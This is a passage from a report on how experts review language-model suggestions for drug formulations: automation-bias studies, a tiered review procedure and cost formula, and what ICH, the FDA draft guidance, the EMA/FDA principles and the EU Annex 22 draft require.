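The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have experts form a view before seeing the model's. Xu and colleagues randomly varied the order. Among doctors who saw explanations from a language model, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. However, the experiment split 153 doctors into eight groups, so the difference amounts to roughly four people, and the order made no difference to final accuracy.

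Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's answer before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

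Earlier results are also mixed on whether experts should form their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, cite one experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately in this order, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse because they rarely changed their minds. A meta-analysis of 52 studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, supports considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment rather than passing the case between the AI and the expert.

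GPT-4's accuracy probably explains part of this. On its own, it scored about 90% on the cases that Everett and colleagues used, so clinicians who let it influence them were usually following good advice. In the formulation tests published so far, most tablets missed their target and most numerical predictions were poor. Deferring to a model early would do more harm in formulation, at least until someone shows that newer models do better.

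The clinician's answers also influenced the model. In the group where clinicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. An expert who wants an independent second opinion should write down their own view and keep it out of the prompt.

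### A review procedure

The following procedure is inferred from these experiments and from the errors that models have made in formulation. Nobody has tested it as a whole, which is common for advice of this kind. For example, *Sino-US-DrugQA*, a benchmark of questions about drug regulation, proposes automatic citation checks and mandatory expert review but does not evaluate whether they work.

Before opening the model's answer, the reviewer spends ten minutes writing down the dose, the route, the patients, the excipients they would choose and the failure that worries them most. For the fluoxetine tablet, the note might read "mannitol as filler; secondary amine, so no reducing sugars". If the model then proposes lactose, a reducing sugar, the reviewer has to resolve the conflict with their note. Without the note, they could easily read a fluent paragraph about lactose and agree with it.

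Users should prompt the model to give a source for every factual claim, the passage that supports it, and the conditions under which the claim applies, such as the drug's salt form, the excipient's grade and the storage temperature. They should also ask what information was missing and which result would change the recommendation.

Showing a system's uncertainty can help reviewers catch its errors, although the evidence is modest. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists checked whether images of pills matched the prescription, with help from an image-recognition system. When the system wrongly approved a misfilled bottle, pharmacists who saw its uncertainty caught the error 25 times out of 30 (83.3%), compared with 23 out of 30 (76.7%) for those who did not. Each pharmacist saw only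 two such bottles. When the system wrongly rejected a correct bottle, which happened 16 times per pharmacist, the two groups caught the error 86.2% and 81.2% of the time.

Lester and colleagues showed the spread of 50 predictions from the system. A language model's statement that it is 80% sure is much less informative than that spread, because stated confidence has matched accuracy poorly in other tests. Reviewers can use stated confidence to decide what to check first, but not to justify skipping a check.

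The reviewer splits the answer into single claims and marks each as confirmed, contradicted or unsupported, using the searches and calculations each one needs. The experience of Chanda and colleagues' physicians suggests that asking whether a source supports the answer is too easy a test. It may be better to ask whether the cited passage would still be true if the recommendation were wrong. For example, "lactose is a widely used filler" would be true even if lactose were unsuitable for fluoxetine, so it is not evidence for using them together. A stability study of fluoxetine with the recommended grade of lactose would be evidence.

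Approving a claim should take as much work as rejecting it. If reviewers can accept a claim with one click but must write a paragraph to object, they will accept claims when they are tired.

No formulator can judge everything in a recipe, so a second specialist should also review it. An analytical chemist can say whether the planned test would detect the expected breakdown product. A toxicologist can judge the daily dose of a preservative, and a manufacturing specialist can judge whether the lubricant will cause trouble in a large mixer. The second reviewer should receive the recipe and the open questions, but not the model's explanation or the first reviewer's verdict, because either could bias their judgment.

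Specialists will sometimes disagree. When three dermatologists rated the correctness of AI explanations in Xu and colleagues' study, their agreement was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Everett and colleagues' graders, who used a detailed scoring guide and discussed any large differences, reached 0.91 on a different measure. The figures aren't directly comparable, but written criteria probably help. If two reviewers still disagree about whether a drug reacts with an excipient, a three-week storage test is a better way to settle it than deferring to the more senior reviewer.

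**Records.** The team saves the prompt, the model's name and version, the date, any documents the software retrieved, and the complete answer, because running the prompt again may not reproduce that answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the preprint of Everett and colleagues' trial, mentions that GPT-4 could suggest different diagnoses to different clinicians for the same case. Chanda and colleagues chose a model they could host themselves partly to keep the version fixed, which they say internet-only services do not allow.

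For an agent, the record should list every tool it used, in order. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) warns that an agent can combine individually correct operations into an invalid sequence, so checking each step separately isn't enough.

The reviewer also records why they accepted the recommendation. The reason should be specific enough for a later reader to test, such as "Mannitol cannot expose an aldehyde group, and the blend lost less than 1% of the drug in four weeks", rather than "Looks reasonable". The reader can then also see which data someone would need to collect again if the supplier changed.

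**Pass criteria.** Before making any batches, the team should write down which result counts as a pass, how many batches it will make, and which result would make it abandon the recipe. Otherwise a hopeful team can change the pass limit after seeing the results, and the choice of limit alone can determine whether a formulation passes, as it did for Awasthi and Banerjee's mixture of atenolol and SmartEx. At least one of the planned tests should check for the failure the expert was worried about at the start.

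### More review where more is at stake

Applying all of this to every chatbot answer would be absurd. The review of organic synthesis argues that AI systems need stronger validation as they gain authority over physical experiments, and the same idea works for formulation:

| Use of the model's answer | Likely cost of an error | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | A few minutes | The user discards bad ideas |
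| Small laboratory prototype | Materials and a few days | One formulator writes down their own view, checks names, doses and known incompatibilities, and sets pass criteria |
| Long stability study or larger batch | Months of work | The full procedure, with an analytical or manufacturing specialist as second reviewer |
| Material for human trials | Harm to volunteers | The full procedure plus a toxicologist, with independent evidence for every claim that affects safety |

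A simple calculation shows why the effort should rise so steeply. Leaving harm to people aside, a review saves more than it costs if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W,

where p is the share of recipes with a serious fault, d is the share of those faults that reviewers catch, and L is the cost of letting one through. On the other side, c is the cost of the review itself, f is the share of good recipes that reviewers wrongly reject, and W is the cost of losing a good recipe.

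Suppose that 30% of a model's recipes have a serious fault, and that reviewers catch 60% of these but wrongly reject 10% of the good recipes. If a failed prototype wastes 16 hours and replacing a good recipe takes 8 hours, catching faults saves an average of 0.3 × 0.6 × 16 = 2.9 hours per recipe, and wrongful rejections lose 0.7 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.6 hours. The review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 2.3 hours per recipe.

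For a stability study that would waste 400 hours if the recipe were faulty, the limit on review time is about 23 hours, even if earlier tests have reduced the share of faulty recipes to 10%. In brainstorming, a bad idea might waste 15 minutes. Reviewing it would then save less than 3 minutes on average, while wrongful rejections would still lose over half an hour, so a formal review would waste more time than it saved even if the review itself took no time.

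These figures are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. The formula is also inadequate once people take the product, because an injury to a volunteer shouldn't be measured in working hours.

Automated laboratories need a different kind of review. Craig, Bannigan and colleagues tested 128 mixtures in just over a week. At 20 minutes per mixture, reviewing them all would take a formulator about 43 hours, more than a normal working week. It would make more sense to review the list of permitted ingredients and their limits once, have software enforce them, and examine only the mixtures that do well.

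The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) recognises that experts can become a bottleneck, and favours focusing their attention on the most uncertain decisions. That is sensible if uncertainty is measured reliably, but if the estimate comes from an overconfident language model, the worst errors may never reach an expert. Reviewing a random sample of the confident answers as well would show whether this is happening.

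### Is heavy review worth its cost?

Some researchers see language models mainly as a source of ideas. Abdulkarim and colleagues think they could help with early ideas and quick excipient selection, with experiments to verify the output. On this view, a bad recipe adds little expense because a company tests its prototypes anyway. Evidence of actual harm is also scarce. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of AI in pharmacy practice, considered 1,733 papers, of which only 265 discussed risks to patients, and those risks were theoretical or potential.

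This argument is convincing for faults that appear quickly, such as a soft tablet or slow release, but weaker for faults that the usual tests can miss for years, like the lactose impurity in ADVANZ PHARMA's thyroid tablets. A company could test the argument by randomly sending half of a model's recipes straight to the laboratory and the other half through review first, then comparing the hours spent per successful formulation and the faults that appear over a year or more of storage. If both groups had similar hours and faults, reviewing recipes for prototypes would be hard to justify.

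Reviewers also make mistakes. In Lester and colleagues' study, pharmacists working without AI help failed to reject about 19% of the misfilled bottles. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians using the model were no more accurate than the model alone. Experts can be too suspicious as well. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice in roughly 75% of studies of the question, even after hearing that it was more accurate than they were, and that the effect was strongest among highly trained experts. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, pharmacists' trust fell most when the AI challenged a correct decision they had already made. A strict formulation reviewer might therefore reject sound but unusual recipes, and a reviewer who has seen several silly suggestions might stop reading the good ones.

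A fair test would compare different amounts of review on recipes whose laboratory results are already known. Researchers could plant errors in some of the recipes, leave others intact, and randomly assign formulators to a quick checklist or the full procedure. They would count the errors caught, the good recipes rejected and the hours spent. A third group could design the same products without a model, which would show how often formulators make such errors themselves. Researchers could also test directly for automation bias in formulation by showing some reviewers the model's persuasive explanations with the recipes and others only the recipes.

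Models may also narrow the search for a formulation. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) notes that language models in chemistry and materials science tend to give generic or typical responses. Háber and colleagues found substantial overlap between the supplement recipes of six models from different companies, with recurring ingredients and partly the same literature. Some overlap is reasonable, because all six models had the same prompt and some ingredients have more evidence behind them. A model could also widen the search for a small company whose only formulator always begins with the same two fillers. To test whether models narrow or widen the search, researchers could give the same drug to teams with and without a model, then compare how many approaches each group tries and how good its best product is. The expert's own list of excipients might broaden a narrow search by adding candidates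 that the model did not suggest, whereas rejecting more recipes would not.

Formulators who always start from a model's recipe may gradually lose the ability to judge one. Medical Economics mentions a similar decline in skill among endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies. *In defence of the drug, two hearts, one profession* argues that pharmacists without training in the molecular sciences cannot critically evaluate a model's output. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the doctors who were right only when the AI was right had also been less accurate without it. This is partly true by definition, since a weaker doctor is less likely to solve a case that the AI gets wrong.

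There is no comparable evidence on formulators. To collect it, a company could have some formulators write down their own recipe before opening the model's, let others start from the model's recipe, and test both groups without AI at the start and after two years. If only those who started from the model's recipe got worse, the ten-minute note would be worth keeping even on projects where the model made no mistakes.

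## What do drug regulators require when a language model has advised on a formulation?

A company can ask a chatbot which filler to use without a regulator's permission, but it needs permission to test the product in people and to sell it. By then it must justify the formulation with data, and a choice such as mannitol needs the same support whether Claude, a textbook or a colleague suggested it. Rules written specifically for AI matter mainly when a company submits a model's output as evidence, such as a predicted compatibility instead of a measured one.

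As of early December 2026, the main documents on AI in this field are an FDA draft, a list of principles from FDA and EMA, and a draft annex to the EU's manufacturing rules. None is a binding rule in force. Two older guidelines, ICH Q8 and ICH Q9, have much more influence on what a company has to show.

### What the company has to justify

ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation, brings regulators and drug companies together to agree on common guidelines. Q8 covers the part of a marketing application that explains how the company developed the product. For a fluoxetine tablet with mannitol as the filler, the justification might look like this:

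| What Q8 asks for | What the company could show |
|---|---|
| Compatibility of the drug with the excipients | Drug remaining, and breakdown products found, after storing the mixtures in heat and moisture |
| A reason for each excipient, its amount and its relevant characteristics | Why mannitol and not lactose, and why this grade and amount |
| Compatibility of excipients with each other, where relevant | Little in a simple tablet, but more in a syrup with two preservatives |
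| Proof that excipients keep doing their job throughout the shelf life | Dissolution tests on stored tablets as well as fresh ones |
| How the formulation changed from first concept to final product | The prototypes, the reasons for each change, and any differences between the trial batches and the product for sale |
| A reason for any range allowed in an excipient's amount | Acceptable tablets at both ends of the range |

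The application also needs evidence that the excipients are safe. For common excipients, the company can start with FDA's Inactive Ingredient Database. A chatbot could help draft the reasons in the second row, but it can't supply the measurements. If a company wanted to sell one of the lornoxicam tablets that ChatGPT designed, it would have to explain why a sustained-release product contains a disintegrant. A comparison of tablets with and without the disintegrant might justify including it, but the fact that ChatGPT chose it would not.

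Under Q9, a company starts by asking what might go wrong, how likely that is, and how bad the consequences would be. The effort and paperwork should then match the risk.

One method that Q9 lists, failure mode and effects analysis, often multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. For example, a team using a scale from 1 to 5 might rate the Maillard reaction between fluoxetine and lactose 4 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 3 for difficulty of detection, which gives a combined score of 48. Replacing lactose with mannitol would lower the likelihood to 1 and the combined score to 12. If the team instead kept the lactose and developed a sensitive test for the resulting impurity, the difficulty of detection could fall to 1 and the combined score to 16. That is almost as low as the score for mannitol, even though the test does not prevent the impurity from forming.

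These scores are invented. Real scores depend partly on who assigns them, and the 2023 revision of Q9 warns about this subjectivity. A language model can fill in such a table in seconds, but the scores are only as reliable as the chemistry they are based on.

### FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes uses that only make work more efficient, such as drafting an application, as long as they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

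Choosing excipients would not normally count as drug discovery, which is the search for the active ingredient. A chatbot's early suggestions probably fall outside the draft anyway, because the company never uses them as evidence. FDA encourages companies to ask if they are unsure.

For uses within its scope, the draft sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
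2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence the company will use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Model risk in the third step combines ratings of model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong answer would be, taking into account how likely that outcome is.

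In one of FDA's examples, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence of a wrong decision is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its overall risk is medium. In the other example, a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a potentially life-threatening side effect. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the overall risk is high.

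### Two uses of the same model

Neither example involves formulation, so the following two cases are hypothetical. In both, a company has a new drug that contains a secondary amine. In the first case, the company asks a language model for excipients to test. In the second, it wants to skip the compatibility study and rely on the model's prediction.

| | Listing candidates | Replacing the study |
|---|---|---|
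| Question | Which excipients should we test with this drug? | Will this filler degrade the drug to a harmful extent within the shelf life? |
| Context of use | The model suggests 20 excipients, a formulator edits the list, and the laboratory tests all that remain | The model predicts that the filler is compatible, and the company submits the prediction instead of a measurement |
| Model influence | Low, because the formulator decides what to test | High, because there is no other evidence |
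| Decision consequence | Low: some wasted tests, or a good excipient overlooked | High: patients could take a degraded drug |
| Model risk | Low | High |

FDA might rate these cases differently, but the gap between them is large. The first company would need hardly any evidence about the model. If the model listed lactose and the formulator missed the problem, the stressed mixtures would have a good chance of revealing it, and the company would submit those measurements. A sensible company would still keep the prompt and answer as part of its normal review.

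The second company has to show that the model itself can be trusted. For a high-risk model, FDA may ask for the model's architecture, its training data and the methods used to prevent overfitting, among many other details. If the company started from a model trained by someone else, it should also specify that model's training data. A company that builds its own small model can provide this information, but one that uses ChatGPT or Claude mostly can't, because the developers do not publish their full training data.

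The company also needs test results, with confidence intervals, on data that the model did not see in training. Suppose it wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the model detects at least 95% of incompatible pairs. (FDA sets no such threshold.) If the model makes no mistakes, the number of incompatible pairs n that the company has to test is the smallest for which

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which is 59. With a single miss, 59 pairs would no longer be enough. If one pair in ten is incompatible, a random sample would need about 590 pairs to include 59 incompatible ones.

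Using pairs already known to be incompatible would be quicker, but many are in published papers, and a general-purpose model may have been trained on them. The company would therefore need unpublished results or new experiments. FormulationDE, which has an accuracy of 0.75, would almost certainly fail such a test.

Running that many experiments to avoid one three-week study makes no sense for a single drug. Testing the model might make sense for a large company that already has hundreds of old compatibility results and expects to use the model on many new drugs. The company would still have to show that the old drugs were similar enough to the new ones for the test results to apply to them.

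Testing is still needed even if a formulator will check each prediction. When a person is part of the process, FDA wants the evaluation to cover the person and the model together. Experts often accept wrong advice, so a proper test would include wrong predictions and count how many the formulators caught.

FDA lists several options for when the evidence is too weak. The company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or drop the intended use. In this case, the obvious evidence to add is the compatibility study that the company hoped to avoid. The model could still suggest which mixtures to test first.

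The company might argue instead that it will have other evidence, because it will test the finished tablet's stability anyway. That could reduce the model's influence and lower the risk to medium, as with the vials. The argument is reasonable only if the stability tests can detect the likely breakdown products, unlike ADVANZ PHARMA's older methods.

### How firm is the FDA draft?

FDA published the draft in January 2025 and marked every page "Draft — Not for Implementation". No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, and FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which also lists documents from 2026, still calls it a draft. Even a final version would not be law. In FDA guidance, "should" means "recommended", and companies can use another approach if it meets the legal requirements.

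The draft also draws on somewhat old experience, including more than 500 submissions with AI components that FDA's drug centre received from 2016 to 2023. Most of these probably involved conventional machine learning, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The ideas of context of use and model risk come from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. They work well for language models too, but the long list of technical details suits a model a company has built for one purpose much better than a chatbot.

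FDA may issue more guidance. Its *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) includes a planned document on AI and quality in drug manufacturing. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that FDA added another in July, on checking the software of AI systems used in manufacturing and clinical investigations. FDA is not obliged to publish either document.

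The pace of the FDA's work on AI is hard to predict because several of the people who led it have left. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, lists the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer among the departures. The acting commissioner said AI was still a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft guidance named as a contact for questions, told Bilodeau that it was now unclear who led FDA-wide efforts.

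Since 16 November 2026, following an executive order, FDA has used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for artificial intelligence in new public documents, so readers may need those terms to search for them. Existing guidance stands as written, and the change creates no new duties for companies.

### The joint principles and the European draft

In January 2026, EMA and FDA jointly published ten short principles in *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026). They cover AI that generates or analyses evidence, from laboratory studies to manufacturing and monitoring after approval. Like the FDA draft, they call for a clear context of use, validation in proportion to risk, and tests of the complete system, including how people interact with it. They also call for traceable records, regular re-evaluation, and a team that understands both the AI and the subject it is used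 for, which for formulation means a model specialist and a formulator.

The principles contain no thresholds or required tests, so a company could not fail an inspection on them alone. Bleifer (2026), in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, says they fall short of formal industry guidance but signal what both regulators will ask for later. The EU's general AI law adds little. Most uses of AI in the life cycle of a medicine will not be subject to its requirements for high-risk systems, according to *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

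The European draft on manufacturing is much stricter about language models. In July 2025, European regulators proposed adding an Annex 22 on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines consistently and to the right quality. According to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, the annex would require companies to define a model's intended use, choose suitable performance measures, control the test data, manage changes and monitor the results.

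The draft would allow critical uses only for models whose parameters stay fixed and which always give the same output for the same input. Critical uses are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Generative AI and language models should not be used for these. European Pharmaceutical Review points out that they could still be used for non-critical tasks.

Many respondents to the consultation opposed banning a whole technology and preferred rules based on intended use, controls and oversight, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026). GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reconsidering the exclusion and scheduled a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

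Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that language models would struggle to meet the draft's other requirements even if the ban were lifted. A company can't prove that its test data are new to a model if it doesn't know what the model was trained on. The reasons a model gives for an answer may be written after the fact, and its probabilities do not reliably show whether a statement is true. The second company in the example above would face the same problems with FDA.

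Annex 22 is not in force. EMA (2026) told industry representatives in February that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments and that it expected a final version by the end of the year. In mid-November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still described it as a draft. Once adopted, it would carry more weight in practice than the joint principles, because European inspectors assess factories against the GMP guide.

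Even the strict version would hardly affect a formulator who asks a chatbot for ideas, because early laboratory development is not GMP manufacturing. It would affect a company that let a language model decide how long to mix a commercial batch with magnesium stearate, a decision that influences how the tablets dissolve. Material for human trials also comes under GMP, so GMP can apply earlier in a project than a research team expects.

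### What remains unclear

A new version of a chatbot does not affect a formulation that a company has already made and tested, because the measurements are still valid. The new version does matter if the company relies on the model's predictions. FDA's draft guidance recommends judging the effect of each change and repeating some of the credibility work if necessary, but its discussion of changes focuses on models used in manufacturing. It gives no specific advice for a commercial chatbot whose developer can change the model, its hidden instructions or its search function without the user knowing.

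The company could repeat its test of 59 incompatible pairs after every update, but each repeat gives an inadequate version another chance to pass by luck. A model that detects just under 95% of incompatible pairs has about a 5% chance of passing. If the company tested ten such versions and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 39%. The company would need fresh test pairs or a stricter standard, and the draft does not specify which. Hosting a fixed copy of a model avoids unannounced changes.

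The wording of the question affects the risk rating. The first company asked which excipients to test, and a wrong answer would have had minor consequences. If it had asked which excipients are safe to use in the tablet, a wrong answer could harm patients. The model's influence would still be low but the consequence would be high, so the risk would be medium, as for FDA's vials, even though the model did the same work. Companies therefore have some freedom to choose a question that makes the risk look low, which is a good reason to discuss the question with FDA early.

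Neither the FDA draft nor the joint principles clearly settles whether a company must disclose that a chatbot suggested the original formulation. Under Q8, the company should describe the formulation's history from its first concept, but the guideline was not written with language models in mind. If every claim in the application rests on the company's own measurements, the origin of the idea probably makes little difference to the regulator's decision.

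A summary of the literature is harder to classify. If a company asks a model to review the safety of methylparaben and pastes the result into its application, that could count as drafting, which the FDA's draft guidance excludes. But if the summary is the main reason for accepting 10% methylparaben in a tablet, an invented or misread study could affect patient safety, and the exclusion would no longer apply. The safest course is for a toxicologist to read the original studies and for the company to cite those.
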